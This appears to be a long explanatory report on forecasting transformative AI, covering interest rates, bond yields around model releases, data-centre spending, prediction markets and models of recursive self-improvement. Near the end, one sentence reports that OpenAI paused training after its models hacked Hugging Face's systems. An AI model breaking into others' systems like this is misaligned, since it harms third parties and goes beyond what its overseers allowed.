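Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. In a larger sample, where they estimated real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary interest rates, the figure was 0.2 points, and expected growth explained only 1 percent of the variation in real rates.

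They put more trust in changes over time, since these remove fixed differences between countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one point, the real rate rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth never explained more than 10 percent of the changes in rates.

These data provide little evidence about a jump to 30 percent growth. To keep out noise from financial crises, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The results mostly held when they put those cases back, but even the full sample contains nothing close to transformative AI.

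There is even less evidence on extinction, and it comes from individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it doesn't show how a shared danger would affect interest rates.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

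Faster growth raises rates only if people can be fairly sure of it. When growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth. With σ = 1, an extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by a point, but an increase in the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 14 percent cancels that rise. This is because people who might lose their jobs want savings, even if they might instead become very rich.

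Consuming more may also not make people feel that they have enough. If they care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's consumption equally gives them no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, and Chow and colleagues accept a version of this problem. New goods can keep money valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045, for example, has good reason to save for it. Neither exception applies to the expectation of extinction, which would still raise rates.

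Another objection is that only a small elite may benefit from AI, while everyone else keeps saving. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors influence prices the most, so if the elite expects to become much richer, its reluctance to save should affect prices more than everyone else's saving does. This argument holds only if the people who expect to gain from AI are also the ones whose saving sets the price of safe bonds.

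Investors who disagree with the market may also be unable to correct it. Suppose Maria is convinced that transformative AI will arrive in 2035. She can borrow 30-year bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. If the real rate rises by one point, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years loses about a quarter of its value, and she makes a large profit. But she profits only once other investors agree with her. Until then she has to pay the bonds' owner the return they earn, and a temporary fall in rates could ruin her. If the others change their minds only when AI arrives, her winnings will be of little use to her, because she will already be rich or everyone will be dead.

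She could instead borrow cheaply and spend the money now, as Chow and colleagues suggest, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. But few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate, so such borrowing puts only weak pressure on bond prices.

### Bond yields around AI releases

If the Ramsey rule is a good guide, yields should rise when AI progresses faster than expected. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures.) Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US Treasury bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower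 six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some of the models.

Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance would produce a fall that large. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random trading days from the same years 5,000 times. In another, they kept the dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which accounts for companies timing their releases in response to one another. The second test excludes releases after early July 2025 because it requires a long stretch of data after each release.

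They also split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of release (17 releases) or later (13). The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value of 0.04 means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme about 4 percent of the time.

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
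|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Metaculus date moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi's third test is more direct. They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the rankings. Over the shorter window, yields fell more when the date moved earlier, with a correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and a corrected p-value of 0.003 for all the bonds together. Over the longer window, the relationship almost disappeared.

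Some other event could have caused the fall. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 1 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the fall around the 17 encouraging releases statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, that fall remained after adjustments for economic news, stock market volatility and the tone of news reports.

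*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study with more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The net effect over all 47 releases was roughly zero.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they found the same pattern with weaker significance. A few dozen releases can be divided in many ways, such as open or closed, Chinese or not, and close to the frontier or behind it, and some divisions will look important by chance. The fall in yields around closed releases has held up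 better than any explanation of which releases cause it.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken literally, the simple model implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. With σ = 0.5, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or else lowered the yearly chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. American consumption usually grows by only 2 or 3 percent a year, so the first total would mean that investors roughly halved their growth forecasts during three years of rapid AI progress, which is hard to believe.

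A change in the probability of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price. It did change for long maturities, although the evidence is only marginally significant for some of them.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider models in which yields can fall while expected growth rises, including one that depends on unequal gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while those who mainly hold safe bonds may expect lower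 wages and save more.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation is a savings glut. If the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of extra income, demand for safe assets will rise. This can happen even if nearly everyone expects to consume more.

AI could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would increase the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. Yields would fall by about 0.7 points according to the main text, or 1.01 according to the notes. By the smaller estimate, investors would have to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.014 points to lower yields by 0.1 points, which is far more plausible than the changes in the simple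 model.

But the price of insurance against an American government default hardly moved around the releases. The gap between corporate and government yields also didn't widen around the encouraging releases, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI news may have made companies look safer at the same time. Kung and Paron also assume that Congress won't give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

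But companies that expect AI to pay off want to borrow and invest, which pushes real interest rates up. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argues from the experience of the 1990s that real rates might have to rise. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may lower them over the medium term, though PIMCO manages bond funds and would benefit if rates fell.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were good news in a broader sense. Metaculus's probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of half a percentage point around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the encouraging ones. But that probability was already above 95 percent by late 2023, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the earliest models.

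Investors probably react to news about AI, but nobody has established what the reaction means. This also weakens the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield isn't good evidence that investors think transformative AI is far away.

### Capital spending as a forecast

Companies' spending on data centres gives some indication of what they expect from AI. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 2.4 percent of American output. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of output during the late-1990s boom.

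Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out what these companies must believe for their spending to make sense. In their model, a company keeps investing until the last dollar just pays for itself, so the amount of equipment it wants rises in proportion to productivity. The spending expected through 2027 is worthwhile only if productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor of about 2.7, which would add around 5 percentage points to American output by 2030.

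Wachter and Wachter's highest scenario adds 58 points. It assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. They chose that probability to cover the wide range of industry forecasts, so the spending itself is much better evidence for the 5 points than for the 58. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* likewise treats the larger scenarios as unlikely extremes.

Expected long-run growth in the model is about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. Growth depends on rare jumps that may never come, so people keep buying bonds as insurance. If the model is right, low interest rates are consistent with enormous AI investment. The model leaves out extinction and other harm from AI.

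Executives can also be wrong together, as many were about telecommunications. Their spending is weak evidence about distant dates anyway, because AI chips become outdated within several years. A company that buys them in 2026 needs strong demand by about 2030, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

### Share prices

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Faster growth increases future profits, but if it also raises interest rates, those profits are worth less today. In the simplest model, the price of a share is its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. If ρ is 3 percent and expected growth rises from 2 to 4 percent, the share price falls from 20 to about 14 times the dividend when σ is 0.5, but rises from 50 to 100 times the dividend when σ is 2. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below one, and therefore about whether faster expected growth should raise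 or lower share prices.

Chow and colleagues add that high share prices can only reflect AI that goes well, because shares are worthless after extinction. The profits may go to unlisted companies, such as OpenAI in 2023, or governments may take them. A high share price for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, shows that investors expect large chip sales, but useful yet limited AI could produce those sales. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved in a consistent direction around the 30 releases.

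### Betting on the date directly

Prediction markets seem to avoid these problems, because traders buy contracts that pay out if a named event happens. They can work well over short periods. Björkegren mentions a market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5, where the price began to rise around August 3, 2025, a few days before the release.

Distant questions are different because the money is tied up for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by late 2040, and the true chance is 3 percent. A trader who knows this and bets against it can expect to receive 97 cents in 14 years. If she can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, that is worth only 56 cents to her today. The contract could therefore trade as high as 44 cents, implying a 44 percent chance, before she had any reason to bet against it. Some platforms pay interest on traders' stakes, which removes most of this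 problem.

Even with interest, nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, and money won by betting on extreme abundance may hardly matter, so market prices will tend to understate the probability of both. Traders also have to trust that the platform will still exist in 2040 and that its judges will interpret "superintelligence" as they did.

### What one price can reveal

An interest rate is a single number, and very different beliefs can produce it. In the simple model with σ = 1, each of these would raise the 30-year real rate from 2 to 2.5 percent:

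| What investors expect | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction within 30 years | 14% |
| Growth jumps from 1 to 30 percent in ten years' time | 14% |
| Growth rises from 1 to 1.5 percent now | 100% |
| Growth rises from 1 to 2 percent in 15 years' time | 100% |
| Growth rises from 1 to 2 percent now, with random yearly shocks of about 10 percent | 100% |

Other prices can rule out some of these possibilities. If growth will change only after ten years, the ten-year rate should not move. An immediate change would raise both rates. Share prices might help distinguish expected growth from expected extinction. But each comparison needs a model of how people feel about risk and who will receive the gains, and the studies of AI releases show how much the answer depends on the model.

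The extent of AI progress is the hardest thing to infer from a bond price. If the 14 percent chance were of growth at 100 percent a year instead of 30 percent, the 30-year rate would still be 2.5 percent, because in both cases almost all of the bond's value comes from the 86 percent chance that such growth doesn't happen.

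## Models of a stall, steady progress or an intelligence explosion

A trend forecast assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. AI could break this assumption in a way that solar panels cannot, because AI can do some of the research that improves AI. If each improvement makes the next one easier, progress could accelerate without more people or chips. If good ideas become scarce faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress will slow.

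The statistician Irving John Good described the fast version of this process in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, which is close to the modern idea of superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought somebody would probably build the first such machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that the website boyswhocriedai.lovable.app now lists among failed AI predictions.

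The missed date doesn't refute Good's argument, but the argument doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. If they do, an explosion need not follow, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each machine could design a better one but take longer to do it than the machine before.

### One equation for three futures

A single equation can describe all three possibilities:

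growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*^*e*

Here *A* is AI capability relative to today, so it starts at 1, and *g* is today's growth rate. The exponent *e* is the net effect of feedback and diminishing returns. If they cancel out, *e* is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If *e* is 0.1, growth becomes 7 percent faster each time capability doubles, and if *e* is −0.2, it becomes 13 percent slower.

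After *t* years, capability is (1 − *egt*)^(−1/*e*), or simply e^(*gt*), with e here the base of natural logarithms, when the exponent is zero. With *g* at 0.69 a year, capability doubles in about the first year in every case:

| Exponent | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.7 | 14 | 77 |
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 70 | 135,000 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 368 | No value: the equation diverges after 7.2 years |

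No real capability becomes infinite. Progress would run into a shortage of chips or electricity, or have to wait for experiments to finish, long before the equation diverged, and ability may also have final limits. The equation can show how soon an acceleration would become dramatic, but not where it would end.

Small differences in *e* have very large effects after ten years but are hard to detect in a short record. For example, suppose a technology starts by doubling every year and has the same volatility as transistor costs, 0.24. If *e* is 0.1, its growth averages 0.78 a year in the first three years and 1.02 in the next three. The difference between the two periods, also 0.24, is barely larger than its typical error of 0.20, so a forecaster could easily mistake it for noise.

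A slowdown is just as easy to miss. With *e* at −0.2, capability would still grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, compared with 2.0 on a steady trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves haven't flattened so far, but a slowdown this small might not be visible in them yet.

The value of *e* also depends on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady number of points each year, so its percentage growth falls as the index rises. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as the exponential of the index, which gives steady percentage growth over the same period.

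### From research effort to better software

Tom Davidson built a much fuller model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it.

1. Estimate how much computing it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive work, and how much less is enough for 20 percent of it. The difference is the gap that developers have to cross.
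2. Let companies buy more chips and write more efficient software. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.
3. As effective compute grows, let AI take over more tasks, including tasks in chip design and software research.
4. Feed the extra research back into step 2, which makes effective compute grow faster.

Davidson gave AI about a 50 percent chance of crossing the gap in less than three years, a 25 percent chance of crossing it in less than one, and a 20 percent chance of taking more than ten. Much of that range comes from the first step, estimating the size of the gap, which nobody has a good way to measure in advance. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a thousandfold gap would take three years to cross and a tenfold gap would take one.

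Later work has concentrated on software, because companies can improve it without building factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the loop in which AI improves AI software from two others, in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them.

Researchers often summarize the software loop with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1.5, that doubling of research effort produces another one and a half doublings of efficiency, so the next increase in the workforce is larger than the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each increase is smaller than the one before and progress slows. In the simple equation, an *r* above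 1 corresponds to a positive *e*.

The most prominent recent argument for an explosion is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Dong, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites historical data from three areas of AI research that put the returns to research, *r*, at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all AI research and the returns stayed that high, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

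That is a very strong acceleration. In the simple equation, growth becomes ten times as fast when *e* × *g* × *t* reaches 0.9, so for this to happen in 1.5 years, *e* × *g* must be 0.6. If capability meant software efficiency, and it tripled every year, *g* would be 1.1 and *e* would have to be about 0.55, nearly three times the highest value in the table. A smaller *e* would be enough if millions of AI researchers first greatly sped up progress. If they increased *g* to 3, for example, *e* would only need to be 0.2.

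Historical estimates of *r* may also be too high if only software improves. AI researchers made their discoveries while the supply of computing was growing quickly, and some of the gains that seem to come from better ideas may have depended on more computing power. Other industries give less reason to expect acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort.

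### Whether chips would hold back automated research

Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI models. Dong reports an estimate by Chan and colleagues that if AI matched the best researchers and cost about as much to run as today's leading models, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. But the AI researchers would have to share the chips with experiments, which already use most of the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

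How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily take the place of another. If labour's share of research costs is *s*, and the amount of labour grows by a factor of *L* while computing stays fixed, research effort grows by a factor of

(*sL*^ρ + 1 − *s*)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes *L*^*s*. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, a thousandfold increase in labour has very different effects:

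| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 126 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could not raise research effort by more than 50 percent, but if it is 2, a thousandfold increase in labour could start an intelligence explosion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

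Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips. If they must use models close to the largest size, each test takes more computing power as the models grow.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. They estimated that methods of training language models became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Ideas that work mainly at large scale would be of little use if companies stopped training larger models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips became scarce, they might look for, and find, methods that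 don't require more chips.

### What AI companies have measured

Some of the feedback is already visible inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

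The index measures the share of work that AI leads, not how fast the work gets done. Even if its 26 percent were a share of working time, and AI did that share instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74 percent. AI also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true effect could be larger. METR later measured speed more directly, finding that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The share of work that AI led grew more than twentyfold in six months, but the pace of progress only about doubled.

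Other measures also show AI doing more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues report that each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. In one comparison, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with half the time for models from 2025.

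At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the typical researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last steep rise came when staff got access to a new model. This growth shows that OpenAI's researchers find AI useful, but the figures don't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

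METR tested whether AI agents could make discoveries alone, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that a further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then had six AI models try to improve an already fast version, at a cost of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions.

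The test was hard because it started from such a polished version, but automated research would face the same difficulty once it had found the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may pick many apples at first, but its early harvest is a poor guide to how many it will pick once those branches are bare.

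### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists in all, tried to work out whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep progress accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing. Their condition multiplies three effects around the loop:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from software > 1

They set the first factor to 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the third to 6.5, based on the relation between training computing and the Epoch index, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The second factor is the least certain. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

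The evidence suggests that the gain has been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at about 9 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over those 16 points would be only 4 percent per point. To reach 15 percent per point, Claude would have had to make AI research more than nine times as productive. Research also needs computing, so engineers' productivity is only part of research productivity.

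But other plausible inputs reverse this result. Some estimates put software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. That estimate is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per index point has been increasing. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain over those points would average 19 percent per point, above even the original threshold. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

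An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model. If AI eliminated almost all the computing used by one of them, training would still need about half as much computing as before, and progress would slow again until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of research than others, and is especially good at those where a computer can quickly check the answer.

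For the same reason, AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at everything else. It might find long-sought mathematical proofs and more efficient training methods while remaining mediocre at managing a hospital. Such progress could meet the economists' condition for an acceleration in software without producing superintelligence. It could still spread to other skills if a narrow system discovered, say, how to make AI learn new skills from very few examples.

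Expert judgments vary as much as the calculations. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 53 percent of respondents gave at least an even chance to a feedback loop that made technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters about a smaller acceleration, in which the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. AI Impacts' question didn't say when the feedback loop would begin, which may explain much of the difference.

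### What could cause a stall

Much of AI's past progress has depended on rapid growth in spending, which cannot continue for long. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. The largest cloud companies' capital spending is now about 2.4 percent of American output. If it kept doubling every year while output stayed the same, it would reach 38 percent by 2030. The companies would have to slow their spending growth well before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Basil Halperin, one of the nine economists, calls this limit running out of GDP.

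In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how such a slowdown could affect AI progress. They argued that the length of tasks AI can complete should grow in proportion to computing. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing, they found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent success seven years later than the past trend implies. But their model assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion, so it can't show that scarce computing would prevent one.

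Electricity and local opposition may also limit computing before funding does. Americans' resistance to data centres led companies to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with annual spending of $755 billion. Companies can also build elsewhere, so cancellations on this scale would delay progress more than stop it.

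The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown in AI progress from 2027. One reason is the rising cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with answers that a computer can check. When reinforcement learning was 1 percent of the cost of training, a company could do ten times as much of it and spend only 9 percent more in total. Once it is half of the cost, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Developers have therefore used up a cheap source of improvement, and their recent progress may be faster than they can afford to sustain. The argument is weaker if they find a more efficient way to train, as they have before.

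Data could also run short. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what looks like better algorithms is better data. Some of those improvements can be made only once, such as removing the worst text from the training data. AI can create new exercises in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but realistic practice in running a company or treating patients is harder to create.

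*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this argument further. It argues that nobody can get good at solving a kind of problem without examples to practise on, and that most kinds can be found only through slow contact with the real world. On this view, a million AI researchers in a data centre could improve AI's mathematics overnight but would need years of practical use to make it a good diplomat, so superintelligence could arrive slowly even if AI research accelerated enormously. The argument would fail if AI learned to transfer skills from simulated problems to real ones.

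One of Yann LeCun's objections to language models is that their errors accumulate because they write an answer one piece at a time. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, a model would complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. The growth since 2023 in the length of tasks that models can complete is evidence against a strict version of this argument, because models have become better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. But most of those tasks involve software, so the growth doesn't resolve his other objection, that language models lack an adequate internal model of the physical world. If he is right about that, automated researchers might quickly invent a system that has one, or they might share the blind spots of the models they run on, in which case progress could stall.

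Companies could also choose to stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a slower pace across the industry. President Trump rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare a "speed limit" on how fast capabilities grow.

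A pause makes every trend harder to interpret. If all developers stopped for a year, *g* would be zero for that year, and the data would look like a stall even if *e* were positive. Better chips and unused ideas could accumulate during the pause, so progress might be unusually fast afterwards. If only one company paused, its competitors would keep the overall trend going, so the effect would depend on how many companies joined. Estimating the probability of a deliberate stall therefore mostly requires forecasting politics and competition, and models of research are of little help with that.

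### What would tell the paths apart

| Measurement | Favours a stall | Favours steady progress | Favours an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while computing keeps growing as fast as now | Falls for several years | Stays about the same | Keeps rising for several years |
| Pace after the growth of computing slows | Falls close to zero | Falls roughly in proportion | Hardly falls, or rises |
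| Gain in research productivity per index point | Shrinks | Stays below about 15 percent | Stays above about 15 percent |
| Research tasks that only people can do | Stop becoming fewer | Become fewer gradually | Almost disappear, even in choosing experiments |
| Abilities outside software and mathematics | Level off | Improve after a delay | Catch up without years of practical use |

The second measurement would be the most informative, because a self-sustaining acceleration continues without more people or computing. As long as companies keep buying more chips, faster progress may simply result from the extra chips. But no company wants to run this test on itself, and if a shortage of money or electricity slowed them all down, the answer would come too late to help with planning.

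The first measurement will be available sooner. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic could be either a single step up or the start of an acceleration. If the pace is still about 1.9 times the old one at the end of 2027, a single step is the better explanation. If it has reached three or four times the old pace without a matching jump in computing, a positive *e* becomes much more likely. A return to the old rate would suggest that AI had found the easy improvements and that people could not keep up the pace without them. In Ramez Naam's charts, OpenAI's internal tasks lengthened much more slowly than the tasks in METR's tests, which is a reason to look for the change in real work as well as in test scores.

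An explosion might come with little warning. With *e* at 0.2, growth is 16 percent faster than at the start after one year and 71 percent faster after three, which noisy data could easily hide. After five years it is 3.3 times as fast and the change is obvious, but the equation diverges only 2.2 years later.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI late should reconsider earlier, if AI comes to do more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August 2026, and the same increase again would take it just past half in February 2027, although "leading" a task may not meet Sarma and colleagues' standard. Passing half might not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on which is more likely, and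 warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. If a company had automated 90 percent of its research, those who think computing is the bottleneck would expect it to move only slightly faster than before, while those who think researchers are the bottleneck would expect it to be close to an intelligence explosion.

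## How far beyond human ability AI might go

A forecaster could predict the exact year superintelligence arrives without knowing whether it will be somewhat better than the best scientists or able to solve in a day what would take them a century. Extent is harder to forecast than timing because human performance provides a scale only up to the level of the best people. Within that range, researchers can compare a system with a typical lawyer, one at the 90th percentile or the best one alive. Beyond it, they can only compare the system with other machines or measure what it achieves.

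Counting how many people an AI could match doesn't extend a scale of ability beyond the human range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. His win doesn't make him equal to any particular number of players, because adding more weak players would hardly have helped the team.

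### How much room there is above the best people

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) starts from research on human experts. Experts differ from novices mainly in the patterns they have learned, which let a firefighter or a chess master see at once what matters and what will probably happen next. People learn these patterns through practice with feedback, and use them to simulate events in their heads. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, such simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small. A computer can track thousands of variables, so Sotala expects AI to run much larger simulations and to learn more patterns.

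He also argues that human intelligence probably stopped where it did for reasons unrelated to how useful more of it would be. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, food supply limits its energy use, and nerve cells send signals slowly. It would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the same level. Within the human range, extra intelligence seems to stay useful. In a long study of gifted Americans, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter of the top 1 percent later earned patents, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter and 19 percent of a group selected as the top one in 10,000.

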